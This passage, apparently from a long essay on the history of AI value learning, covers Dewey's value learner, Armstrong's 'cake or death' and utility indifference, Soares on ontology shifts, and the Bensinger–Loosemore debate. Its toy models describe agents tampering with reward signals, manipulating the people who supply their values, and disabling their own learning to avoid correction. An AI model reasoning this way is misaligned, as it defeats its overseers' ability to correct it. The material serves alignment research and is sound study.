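|---|---|---|---|
| If the action is Friendly | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% |
| If it isn't | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| AI's new probability that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

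A single objection from its programmers takes the AI from 90% sure that an action is Friendly to 99.9% sure that it isn't, because it thinks they almost never object by mistake. If it expected them to object to one Friendly action in five, the same objection would leave it two-thirds sure that the action was Friendly. So the AI accepts correction only to the extent that it trusts its programmers' judgment.

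Yudkowsky also saw that the design could fail if an AI only attached a strength to each goal and raised or lowered it when certain signals arrived. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote, and such an AI could end up pursuing the signals. In one of his imagined dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. After a patch makes his satisfaction with its goals the real goal, it offers to rewire his brain so that he is as satisfied as possible.

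### Dewey's value learner

Ten years later, Dewey (2011) put the idea into a formula in *Learning What to Value*. He first argued against reinforcement learning. An agent that maximises expected reward does not share the goals of the people who give the reward, so it will do what they want only until it can take over the reward signal, like the pinball player who opens the cabinet. Dewey concluded that very intelligent reinforcement learners "will often work at cross-purposes to us".

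His own agent has a pool of candidate utility functions in place of a reward. It gives each available action a score, which in simplified notation is:

score(*a*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *p*, *a*) × [ Σᵤ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ]

- *a* is the action it is considering.
- *p* is its past, meaning everything it has done and observed so far.
- *h* is an interaction history, one way in which the complete record of its actions and observations might turn out.
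- P(*h* | *p*, *a*) is the probability of that history, given the past and the action.
- *U* is one of the candidate utility functions, and *U*(*h*) is the number it gives to the history.
- P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, given all the evidence in that history.
- Σ means "add up", over the candidates inside the brackets and over all possible histories outside them.

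The agent takes the action with the highest score. If two candidate sets of values rate a history at 10 and 0, and the evidence in that history makes them 70% and 30% likely, the history's weighted average rating is 7.

The agent judges each future by what it would know in that future rather than what it knows now. A later critique, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates why this matters with a drone delivering your sandwich. The drone doesn't know whether you are at home or at work, but it can find out with a little effort. If it judged the result by its current 50–50 guess, both addresses would look equally good whatever it discovered, so it would have no reason to find out. If it instead judges by what it will know later, it checks and delivers the sandwich to the right address.

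The same critique makes a more damaging point about the formula. The part in square brackets assigns a number to each history, so it is an ordinary utility function that never changes. Formally, then, the value learner has a fixed goal like any other maximiser, and only P(*U* | *h*) makes it a learner. One advantage of this is that the agent gains nothing by editing its own memory to record that some easy utility function is the right one. The edit is one of its actions and so part of the history, and it would not count as evidence under a sensible P(*U* | *h*).

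However, nobody could add up all possible histories, and the agent behaves worse when it takes shortcuts. If it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, then tomorrow it will look one step further than it does today and care about things that don't matter to it now. From today's point of view that is a mistake, so it has a reason to stop its future self from looking that far. A person who cared only about the next three years might take out a loan due just after that. Two years later they would be worrying about repaying it, so their best plan today would include a way to stop themselves from worrying.

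Theorists are still working on agents of this type. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, so that it can assign a utility to every possible history. Dewey's formula assumes that histories are complete, but Wyeth and Hutter must handle hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. Some theorists interpret this stopping as a chance that the agent dies.

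### The sealed envelope

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the same kind of agent more simply. Someone writes a set of values on paper, seals the paper in an envelope, and builds an agent whose final goal is to realise the values described in the envelope as fully as possible. The agent hasn't seen the paper, but it can guess at the contents from what it knows about people and the things they write.

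Suppose an agent's goal is to do whatever is written on a paper in a sealed envelope. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the paper asks it to cure diseases and a 40% chance that it asks for new forests, and it has the resources for only one project. The right project is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and opening the envelope reduces the payoff by 1. If the agent acts on its best guess, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it reads the paper first, it is sure to pick the right project and gets 10 − 1 = 9. It would therefore read first, as long as doing so reduced the payoff by less than 4. Before reading, it would also avoid burning down a forest to make room for a laboratory. Its curiosity and caution both follow from wanting to do what the paper says, so neither has to be added as a separate goal.

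This works because somebody has already written the text. Now suppose that the author will write it tomorrow, that the agent can talk to the author tonight, and that its goal is to realise whatever the author writes. Forests are also easier, so the agent could achieve 30 under the forest text and still only 10 under the disease text. If it leaves the author alone, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18. If it talks the author into forests, it gets 30. Persuasion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the agent's score by less than 12, even if the author would have cared far more about diseases.

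Whether the agent gains by swapping the paper therefore depends on how the goal is worded. If "the values described in the envelope" means the original text, swapping the paper achieves nothing. If it means whatever text is in the envelope when the agent finishes, the agent should replace the original with the text it can most easily satisfy.

The example also depends on comparing 30 under one text with 10 under another, and neither text specifies how many forests are worth one cure. If you rescale both so that the best achievable result under each counts as 1, the agent expects 1 whether or not it persuades the author, so it no longer has a reason to interfere. But its makers then need to know the best result it can achieve, which changes as the agent becomes more capable.

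### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, called this behaviour "motivated value selection" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it is learning others. It can't start with none, because then it would have no reason to do anything, including learn. So its present values can affect which values it ends up with.

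A clever agent could influence people's answers subtly, by asking when they were tired or by asking leading questions. It could also choose whichever version of a question gets the answer it wants. In the trolley problem, for example, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of it. In more extreme cases, the agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

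Armstrong's main example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is split 50–50 between valuing cake and valuing death. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 0.5 × 1. But it should ask, because it will then hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability and act accordingly, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

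But a small error in the formula reverses this. Suppose the agent uses its present 50–50 values to judge what it will do after asking. The future in which it bakes a cake is then worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the future in which it kills three people is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from killing three people without asking, so the agent decides not to ask. Armstrong says this error is obvious in a toy model but easy to make without noticing, and he thinks Dewey's paper partly makes it because it doesn't distinguish between worlds that the agent can't tell apart.

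Even with the correct formula, the agent can have a reason not to ask about its values. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will certainly be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it will bake one cake and value only cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values remain 50–50 until someone tells it the answer. So it doesn't ask, and kills three people. If cake had been the easy option, it would have made sacrifices to get the answer.

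What went wrong is that the agent knew which way its values would move and had not already moved them. Ordinary probabilities don't behave like this. If you are 50% sure that it will rain, you can't also expect that tomorrow's forecast will make you surer. The forecast may take you to 90% or to 10%, but on average it has to leave you at 50%, or you should have changed your mind already. Armstrong requires the same of values and calls the rule "conservation of expected ethics". For every action *a* and every candidate utility function *u*:

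E[ P(*u* is correct | *a*) ] = P(*u* is correct)

Under this rule, the agent's actions can change its view of which values are right, but not in a direction it can predict. The envelope agent breaks the rule when it persuades the author, because it knows in advance that doing so will raise the probability of the forest text from 0.4 to 1.

This rule is still too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option, and will find out before it acts whether cake or death is the easy one. It expects a value of 1.5, because it will make three of the easy option, which has a 50% chance of being the moral one. Then it learns that a reliable source is about to tell it "the moral option is the hard one". After hearing this it would make one of the hard option, which is worth 1, so it would prefer not to hear it. The rule doesn't prevent this, because the news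 favours neither cake nor death overall. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as the fact that cake is easy.

An agent that met the stronger condition would not have this problem. It would look for information about values only to make better decisions, and it would never avoid such information. In effect, its actions could reveal the right answer but not determine it. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

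### An agent that doesn't mind changing

Armstrong offers a cruder design that he does know how to specify. The agent maximises one utility function, *u*, until a signal tells it to switch to another, *v*. On switching, its utility becomes:

*v* − E(*v* | it switches) + E(*u* | it doesn't switch)

plus a constant left over from earlier switches. The subtracted term cancels whatever the agent can expect to get from its new values, and the added term compensates it for what it would have got from the old ones. (The signal has to pass through some random process with a tiny chance of blocking it for good, so that "it doesn't switch" is a real possibility.)

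If the agent expects 10 from keeping *u* and only 3 from *v*, its expected utility after switching is 3 − 3 + 10 = 10, so it has no reason to resist. If it arranges for a much easier *v*, from which it expects 30, it still gets 30 − 30 + 10 = 10. Armstrong proves that the agent will act as a pure *u* maximiser before the switch and a pure *v* maximiser afterwards, and will gain nothing by blocking, hastening or influencing the change.

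An agent like this would also do things its makers might regret. One that makes paperclips until Friday and runs a hospital from Monday would melt down the hospital on Friday to make one more paperclip. Armstrong says indifference requires this but grants it may be undesirable. He also notes that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might build other agents without it. And unlike the envelope agent, whose best feature was its incentive to learn what it should value, this agent has no such incentive.

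### Signals that the agent can forge

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter propose keeping the reward signal but changing its purpose. Suppose a user rates each of a robot's jobs from 1 to 10. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise its ratings. Everitt and Hutter's agent would instead treat each rating as evidence about the utility function it should maximise.

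They also restrict the agent's actions so that it has no incentive to tamper with the signal. The restriction refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so nobody has to list every form of cheating in advance. Suppose the robot is considering wiring the button to give a permanent ten. From what it knows about wiring, it predicts a ten for an untidy kitchen, but from its beliefs about the user, it predicts a two. That mismatch could identify the action as tampering even if no programmer had thought about buttons. But the test depends on how accurate the robot's beliefs about the user are, and a robot that thought the user loved untidy kitchens would see no mismatch.

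An agent can forge its observations as well as its rewards. Dewey's utility functions rate histories, which contain only what the agent has done and observed, so an agent that wants to see sunsets could put a screen showing them in front of its own camera. Hibbard, who had by then given up his 2001 design, proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that the agent first use its history to infer a model of the world, and then compute utility from the model. An agent whose job is to keep a hospital ward at 21 degrees would then gain nothing by holding a lighter under the thermometer, because its model would contain a cold ward and a hot thermometer.

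Nate Soares of MIRI illustrates this difference in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) with an operator whose friend needs to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they observe in the second case, but almost nobody who knew the facts would prefer that outcome.

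### When the carbon atoms disappear

Hibbard's remedy requires the makers to specify what the agent should look for in a model it hasn't built yet, and that model may not contain anything that matches.

Soares explains the problem using the example of a system with the simple goal of making diamond. Its programmers think of the world as made of atoms. They label training examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system discovers nuclear physics, and its new model is built from protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, so the tool finds no carbon.

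The system doesn't stop, though. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure of the new physics. Under the new physics every outcome contains zero diamond, so all its plans score the same. Its choice of plan then depends entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that carbon atoms are basic objects after all, so it would spend its time trying to make diamond in a universe it almost certainly doesn't live in.

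A person would recognize a nucleus with six protons as what we used to call a carbon atom. Soares suggests that a system might do something similar if it kept its training examples and reinterpreted them whenever it found a better model. He thinks this approach is promising but that stating it formally will require new ideas. If reinterpreting diamond is this hard, reinterpreting happiness will be harder. The system may at first model its operator as a simple set of preferences and later as a mass of cells, in which it still has to find the preferences.

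### Variables that nobody mentioned

Soares also returned to Hibbard's 2001 design. In his version of the smiley-face critique, the machine builds huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that look happy. To explain why a maximiser would build them, he describes possible worlds by the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience comes from a small region of this space, where the happy-looking things are about two metres tall and matter morally, but Hibbard's goal specifies only their number.

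Suppose the machine has 70,000 kilograms of material. It could support a thousand people of 70 kilograms each, or make 70 million dolls of one gram each. The dolls score far higher, because smaller bodies give more faces per kilogram and the score ignores size and moral worth. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system with a goal like this "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

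Soares supports this with a theorem from linear programming that the maximum of a linear function over a region with flat sides lies at a corner. Human values are surely not linear, and he claims only that other goals behave this way for "intuitively similar reasons". His one real example is from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying and selecting them, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This shows that even a crude search can exploit something its designers never thought about, but not how far a more capable system would go in exploiting such things. In a footnote, Soares says that systems which don't optimise so hard seem a promising line of research.

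An uncertain value learner will have some candidate utility functions that count only real people. Whether they keep it from making dolls depends on how the functions are scaled. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that only real people count and gives a 0.1% chance to the theory that any happy-looking figure counts. The thousand people score 1,000 under both theories. The 70 million dolls have an expected score of 0.001 × 70,000,000 = 70,000, so the agent makes dolls because of a theory it considers almost certainly false. If you rescale each theory so that its best outcome counts as 1, the people win by about 0.999 to 0.001. As with the forests, the agent can't learn which scale to use from the evidence about values.

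Patching the goal works no better than it did with the Outcome Pump. If you require real humans, the machine might drug them. If you then forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly, because it is still maximising the same number.

### Removing the lessons

For most of the paper, Soares considers a system that learns by induction. It builds a model of the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about, and takes the action it expects to lead to the best one. Labelled examples change the ratings. If the ratings are wrong, the natural remedy is to supply more examples, but the system may predict this.

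Suppose an agent rates a world full of animatronics at 100 and a world of happy people at 20. It predicts that further training will lower the first rating, and that it will then create the world of happy people. Because it judges that outcome by its current ratings, it expects 20 if it keeps learning and 100 if it disables the part of itself that learns, so it disables that part if it can. The same reasoning applies to the earlier examples of the AI with three goals and the agent that judged its future cakes by its present values.

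Dewey's agent would avoid this mistake if it could follow the formula exactly, because it would rate each future by the evidence available in that future. Soares' system has only its current ratings and a process that changes them, which is much closer to something people could build. Soares doubts that protected sections of code would stay protected once the system is powerful enough to understand and modify itself. He wants an initial design that gives a low rating to removing its own learning process, and he says no complete proposal for one exists.

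### Noticing what the examples leave open

Soares repeats the story of the tank detector to show that training examples can have blind spots. Someone collecting examples of happy and miserable people could easily forget to include an animatronic figure labeled worthless, because its lack of value seems too obvious to mention. A safe learner would have to notice for itself that the examples don't distinguish people from animatronic figures, and ask about the difference.

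This would solve the problem in the fifteen-label example from the argument about molecular smileys, where two rules fitted every label but disagreed about the new items. A system that kept track of both rules could find a case on which they disagree and ask a human about it. But an enormous number of rules fit any set of examples, and the system can't work out from the examples alone which questions matter most. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether the people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest.

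Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or looking for a compact rule that picks out the ambiguities that matter. A system with a good enough model of its operators might not need to ask them, since it could predict, for example, that they care more about brains than about wind. He also discusses a "do what I mean" design, in which the system models the operator, extracts preferences from that model and rates outcomes by those preferences.

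Then the manipulation problem returns, because the system may rate highly any action that makes the operator easier to please. You can't simply forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks influences them a little. The critique of Dewey's formalism suggests testing such designs by asking whether the machine would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains.

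### Who decides what counts as evidence?

Dewey's value learner can learn whichever utility function its makers intend, but only if they first specify what counts as evidence for it. That specification is the term P(*U* | *h*) in his formula, which he left for others to fill in. In the sealed envelope example, the agent can read the paper inside. But if the paper says "be kind", the agent also needs a rule that turns those words into a number for every possible history, and somebody has to supply that rule.

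An agent could learn its values from its programmers, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 design. He noticed that this was circular, because the AI believes what the programmers type about Friendliness because it believes they are reliable, and it believes they are reliable because they typed that too. He thought this problem was not fatal, since the AI can check some statements about the programmers' reliability for itself. But if the AI started out believing that their statements were worthless, their reassurances might never change its mind.

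Human behaviour is another possible source. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from what people do and then having an AI maximise it. Methods of this kind usually assume that people act effectively to get what they want, and often they don't. If someone loses at chess every week, their moves fit both a player who wants to win but plays badly and one who wants to lose and is good at losing. P(*U* | *h*) can give the first explanation a higher probability only if it includes an account of how people make mistakes, and the moves can't provide one.

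*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) instead proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. If a woman cares about her grandchildren's health and learns that the nursery has lead paint, you can predict that she will want it removed, even if she has never stripped a wall. This should help with new cases, where there is no behavior to learn from yet. It relies on human values having the rational structure that the paper argues for, and on the machine modeling that structure correctly.

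Soares thinks the hardest cases are those in which people don't know what they want. An operator might ask a system to do "what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think". To obey, the system would have to work out which arguments would change the operator's mind and which of those are good. Among humans, an argument that convinces clever and sceptical people is often valid, but a superintelligent search for convincing arguments might find some that are invalid and almost irresistible. Asking the operator to label arguments as valid or invalid wouldn't help, because anyone who finds an argument irresistible will call it valid.

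Soares also raises the possibility of training a system on labelled examples to infer what its operators mean. P(*U* | *h*) would then depend on how people chose the examples and the learning method, and he had just explained how much a set of examples can leave unspecified.

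## Would a machine that understood a written description of good act on it?

Dewey's design left somebody with the job of specifying how words and behaviour count as evidence about values. To many people this looked like a problem that would solve itself. A machine clever enough to be dangerous can surely read, so its makers could describe what is good in ordinary English and leave the rest to the machine. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

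1. An AI can overpower humanity only if it understands people and their language very well.
2. An AI that understands language that well will understand "be good" as we mean it.
3. An AI that understands "be good" as we mean it will be good if we tell it to be.

If all three are true, any machine that a sentence can't make safe is too stupid to hurt anyone. Rob Bensinger parodied this argument in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. His narrator asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that a genie stupid enough to misunderstand him can't have been a superintelligence, so the disaster can't have happened.

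Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State who published the essay *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* in 2012. Loosemore protested that he had never made this argument, and the one he did make is harder to dismiss.

### Does a dangerous machine need language?

Loosemore supports something like the first premise. He argues that a machine must grasp many subtleties to get by in a world full of people, including how to avoid being outwitted by someone trying to shut it down. Bensinger grants this for the finished machine, which he expects to understand our values better than we do. But he thinks the machine that starts the process only needs to be able to write a better programmer than itself. If that programmer can do the same, an intelligence explosion can begin before any machine in the chain understands ethics. Human programmers can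 already rewrite software without being able to state humanity's true preferences.

A machine that could program well before it understood language would be an odd sort of programmer, since much of the work of writing software is finding out what somebody wants it to do. A machine that is only trying to make itself faster could skip that part, because it can measure its own speed. So Bensinger's scenario is possible, but he gives no evidence that programming skill would arrive well ahead of language, and a lot of his later argument depends on that claim.

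### Why "right" might be harder to learn than "blue"

Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many pages on AI safety, has an entry titled *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*. The entry considers a powerful AI that no longer makes ordinary mistakes about language and is told to "do the right thing". It argues that the AI's understanding of "right" might still not match ours.

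The argument depends on the claim that some categories get their boundaries from what people want. Any learner trying to predict the world with short rules would probably end up with a category for water, because water behaves the same way whatever anybody wants. But a botanist who knew every gene of every plant and nothing about gardeners could not pick out the weeds, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want there. In Arbital's terms, the boundary around weeds is value-laden, and the boundary around "right" depends on nearly everything people care about.

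The entry adds that human values take a lot of information to describe. It relies on the orthogonality thesis, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine can't work out human values through intelligence alone and has to get them from data. People underestimate how much data this takes because "right" feels like a simple idea to anyone who already has it.

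The data can also leave something out, as the fifteen labels did in Yudkowsky's example. Suppose eighteen things matter to whether an outcome is right, but only seventeen of them vary in the training examples. Perhaps everyone in every example, good or bad, was free to say no, so the learner can't tell that this freedom matters. Say it gives each of the other seventeen up to 10 points. A decent plan that merits 9 on all eighteen scores 17 × 9 = 153. A plan that merits 10 on the seventeen but takes away everyone's freedom to refuse scores 170, so a machine that maximizes the score chooses it. Arbital calls this pull towards extreme cases edge instantiation.

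People thinking about what is right also face questions that don't come up when they tell blue from green. The entry's example is a dispute in decision theory over whether to judge an act by what it causes or to follow the policy you would have chosen before you knew your situation. Defining "right" as whatever a simulated human would agree to doesn't help, because the simulated human could be swayed by the irresistible arguments that worried Soares.

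A commenter on the entry calls these arguments weak. If values take more information to describe, the learner needs proportionately more data, but the task is otherwise the same. The entry also assumes that the system learns language as a tool for making predictions or plans, and the commenter doubts that anyone can be 90% confident of that. The commenter also objects to the idea of maximising rightness, because someone who says "do the right thing" doesn't usually mean "give every outcome a rightness score and pursue the highest". A machine could instead hold an incomplete set of tentative views about what is right, along with some firm ones about not overriding people's autonomy.

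This reply is strongest when the machine learns from written descriptions as well as labelled cases. In the example of the eighteen factors, the machine has seen no case in which people lost the freedom to refuse, but it may have read many sentences saying that they shouldn't lose it. Text can mention a factor that is the same in every example, but only if someone thought to write about it. The comment also agrees that many people are too optimistic about this happening by default.

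In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, the reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter about catastrophic failures, a reader made a cruder case for the second premise. Bostrom had argued that an AI whose only goal was to make ten paperclips would never stop, because it could always become slightly surer that there were ten. The reader proposed adding "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world" to the goal. If the machine can't understand that, the reader said, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either.

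The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) gives this argument some support in *Superintelligence as superethical* by listing what the word "paperclip" leaves open. It doesn't settle whether staples or C-clamps count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might want to clip it. Even this standard example of a mindless goal takes a good deal of understanding if it is given in words. But Petersen admits that the makers might specify a paperclip without words, by its alloy, shape and size. Nobody has a comparable specification for leaving the world undisturbed.

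### Knowing what someone meant

Most of the critics concentrated on the third premise. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI with the goal of making people smile, which paralyses their faces because that is more efficient than cheering them up. John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), describes Bostrom's revisions to the goal, which fail just as the clauses added to the Outcome Pump did. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

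Bostrom then raises the objection that a superintelligence would surely understand that we didn't mean this. He agrees that it might, but says its final goal is to make us happy, "not to do what the programmers meant ...". It could still use its understanding of what they meant to pursue that goal against their wishes.

*Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who uses the same separation to reassure people. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he says, so a clever robot needn't want to depose its masters. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a desire for power, but it also means that a clever robot needn't want to be good.

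Contraception is the usual analogy. Sex evolved to be pleasant because ancestors who enjoyed it tended to leave more descendants. Plenty of people know this, but knowing it hasn't made them want as many descendants as possible. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) uses the example to show that it isn't far-fetched for a machine to short-circuit its own reward signal, because humans and many other animals have found ways to get this reward without reproducing.

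One objection to the analogy, raised in online discussions, is that quite a few people did try to adopt what they took to be evolution's goals after its discovery. Another is that a species that has grown from a million members to seven billion has hardly failed by evolution's standard, despite contraception. Programmers can also explain their goals to a machine and intervene when it departs from them, which evolution couldn't do with humans. So the analogy shows that a mind can know why it has a desire and still keep it, but not how often this would happen in a machine whose makers were watching and correcting it. The orthogonality thesis has the same limit, since it covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones a given training method would produce.

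### The early system gets its goal first

Perhaps the makers could get around this by making our real meaning the machine's goal. They would program it to do what people mean by their instructions and then instruct it to satisfy our preferences. Bensinger gave seven reasons to doubt that this would be easier than working on human preferences directly:

1. The makers have to program the early system to understand them. They can't tell it to start understanding, because it wouldn't understand that sentence either.
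2. Meaning may be ten thousand separate problems, if brains encode different sorts of content in different ways.
3. Working out what people mean may require a theory of what they want, which is the problem that this route was supposed to avoid.
4. Language might be harder than ethics. It evolved recently, and it may be messier than our values and vary more between people.
5. Even if meaning is easier than ethics, it may still be extraordinarily hard, because no short list of conditions captures what a sentence means.
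6. A machine that understands a command still has a lot of latitude in carrying it out, and may misjudge what the speaker took for granted.
7. Nobody can ask the superintelligence how to write the code that it will grow out of.

The first five are mostly predictions about engineering, and engineers have since built fluent systems without a general theory of meaning. People still argue over how much this weakens Bensinger's case, and what he and the other critics meant by saying the machine knows but doesn't care.

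His seventh point is the central one. Programmers write the goal of the simple early system, which he calls a seed, when neither they nor the seed fully understand human values. A machine that understood those values well enough to advise them on what to write would exist only after they had written the goal. Their imperfect understanding continues to direct the machine long after it understands human values perfectly.

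Bensinger argues that an instruction such as "when you are clever enough to know what good is, drop your present values and adopt that" would also have to be turned into code. The seed doesn't yet know what "good" refers to, so its programmers have to give it signs by which to recognise the right thing. Suppose they tell it to adopt the values of the wisest person, and define wisdom by the number of books someone has published. The grown machine would adopt the values of whoever had published the most books, however well it understood what the programmers meant.

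Bensinger also expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone had solved this. Far more people work on intelligence than on making it benevolent, and intelligence helps with almost any goal. Intelligence can also improve in small steps, because a reasoning machine gets feedback from reality on whether it was right. He thought a machine gets no such feedback on its goodness, and that "a half-good being editing its morality drive" is at least as likely to drift towards 40% goodness as towards 60%. He doesn't argue for those odds, and if being half good includes listening when people complain, the machine does get feedback and might well become better.

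### The nanny who won't listen

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues against a scenario that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker* in 2012, in which an all-powerful computer tries to maximise human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The paper also quotes a version by Muehlhauser, in which an AI rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this, yet the machine that suggests it is supposed to be superintelligent.

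In his replies to Bensinger, he denied ever having said that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous. He was complaining about stories in which a machine can outwit the whole human race, yet believes it is making people happy while every one of them tells it to stop. He considered those two qualities incompatible. A vast literature deals with how mixed and changeable happiness is, and how people may not even want too much of it. He argued that a machine that can't follow any of that will presumably fail at other subtle things, including preventing people from switching it off. Anyone who thinks it would fail only the first test "like a village idiot" and pass the rest, he said, has to explain why.

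The defenders' explanation, which Yudkowsky had already given Hibbard, is that the machine may know what its makers intended but isn't working for that. One reader of the exchange with Bensinger imagined a robot whose goal is to fetch a banana from behind some guards. With few resources, it persuades or pays the guards, but if it has a plasma cannon, it shoots them. Its behaviour changes horribly, although its goal and reasoning stay the same.

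Loosemore, however, held to the story as it was told, in which the machine was *sincerely* pursuing human happiness. On those terms he is right, because forcing a drip on people who are begging the machine to stop is a mistake about its own goal, and a superintelligence shouldn't make it. His opponent in that discussion answered that the machine never had that goal. On this account, the drip makes sense as a way to get what the code actually rewards, which differs from the verbal description, and the difficulty lies in getting the machine to pursue what the description says. This is a good answer, but it implies that the popular versions, which describe a machine that wants to make us happy, are misleading.

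### Doubting its own conclusions

The 2014 paper calls this incoherence the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Loosemore thinks the doomsday scenarios all assume a machine that can't consider that the reasoning behind its conclusions may be wrong. But a clever machine would know that its abstract terms are vague, that its probabilities may be mistaken and that it has to cut its searches short. It would also know that current knowledge may turn out false and that updates to its own reasoning engine may have unexpected effects. So when its engineers tell it that the drip results from a design error, it can't coherently answer "I don't care".

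But the engineers aren't disputing any of the machine's beliefs. They agree that the drip will raise pleasure, but they object to raising it that way. A commenter on the essay suggested that the doctrine is really one of *goal* infallibility. An AI can allow for errors in its reasoning and still have no way of treating its goal as mistaken. If the nanny's goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble some recorded state as closely as possible, the engineers' protests have no bearing on whether the drip does that.

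Loosemore's nanny would have to be uncertain about its goal as well as its reasoning, as Dewey's value learner is. This is a much more sensible design than the one in the scenarios, but the makers would have to build in the uncertainty about the goal, because a machine doesn't acquire it merely by knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes.

Loosemore thought a separate part of the program, which he calls checking code, could supply the correction by comparing what the machine is about to do with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had agreed that such a check was a very good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that is supposed to ask before acting should have asked before rewiring them.

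The two sides are talking about different programs. If the machine maximises satisfaction as a quantity, rewiring the programmers' brains scores well. If every action must first pass a check, the machine has to ask the programmers about the rewiring while their brains are still intact. Loosemore's version, the check, is clearly better, but someone still has to define what counts as an action and what counts as asking, since a machine can phrase a question to get a yes. One critic also doubted that the machine could recognise the inconsistencies that matter to people without already having human values. A strict test would shut it down whenever it tried anything new, and a loose one would miss some disasters.

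Loosemore ends the paper by predicting that a machine of this sort would notice "the logical train wreck in its design" and rebuild itself along safer lines, putting the checking code in the most secure place it could. But by its current goal, a version of itself that gives up the drip would be worse, so it needs some other reason to make the change. He later softened the claim. The 2014 abstract says that the system would modify itself "to make itself safe", but the abstract of his revised version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

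### Motives that work like thoughts

Loosemore attributes the scenarios to one style of AI, in which the machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements, reasons over them with logical rules, and decides what to do using a few goal statements and a utility function. He proposes a design closer to the brain, which he calls swarm relaxation. A great many simple elements, which may mean nothing individually, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's motives would run on the same machinery as its thinking, so a huge amount of context would bear on every choice and no single badly written goal could ruin its behavior.

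Petersen, who relies on a similar idea, explains it with a wedding seating plan. You give each pair of guests a positive or negative score for how well they get on, then look for the arrangement with the highest total. The best plan may separate two friends, because no single pair decides it. In a machine that reasoned this way, "people should be happy" would be one constraint among thousands, and forcibly drugging everyone would violate a large share of the others.

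This seems to be the hopeful side's best answer to critics of the third premise. If understanding and wanting share one network, what the machine learns about consent when it reads should affect what it does. Loosemore also argued that nobody has ever built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, so there are no examples of how one behaves, while there are "approximately seven billion" swarm relaxation intelligences, namely humans.

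Those seven billion have included many murderers, so the design alone does not produce kindness. Most people also have evolved motives, and a machine would have to get its constraints from somewhere else. The seating plan, like the list of eighteen factors, can leave out something important. If nobody records that two guests are suing each other, they may be seated together. A network can also represent a value without being moved by it, just as historians can understand the values of people they despise.

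The weights matter as much as the constraints. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife really did score ten objectives, and Petersen imagines a version with three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
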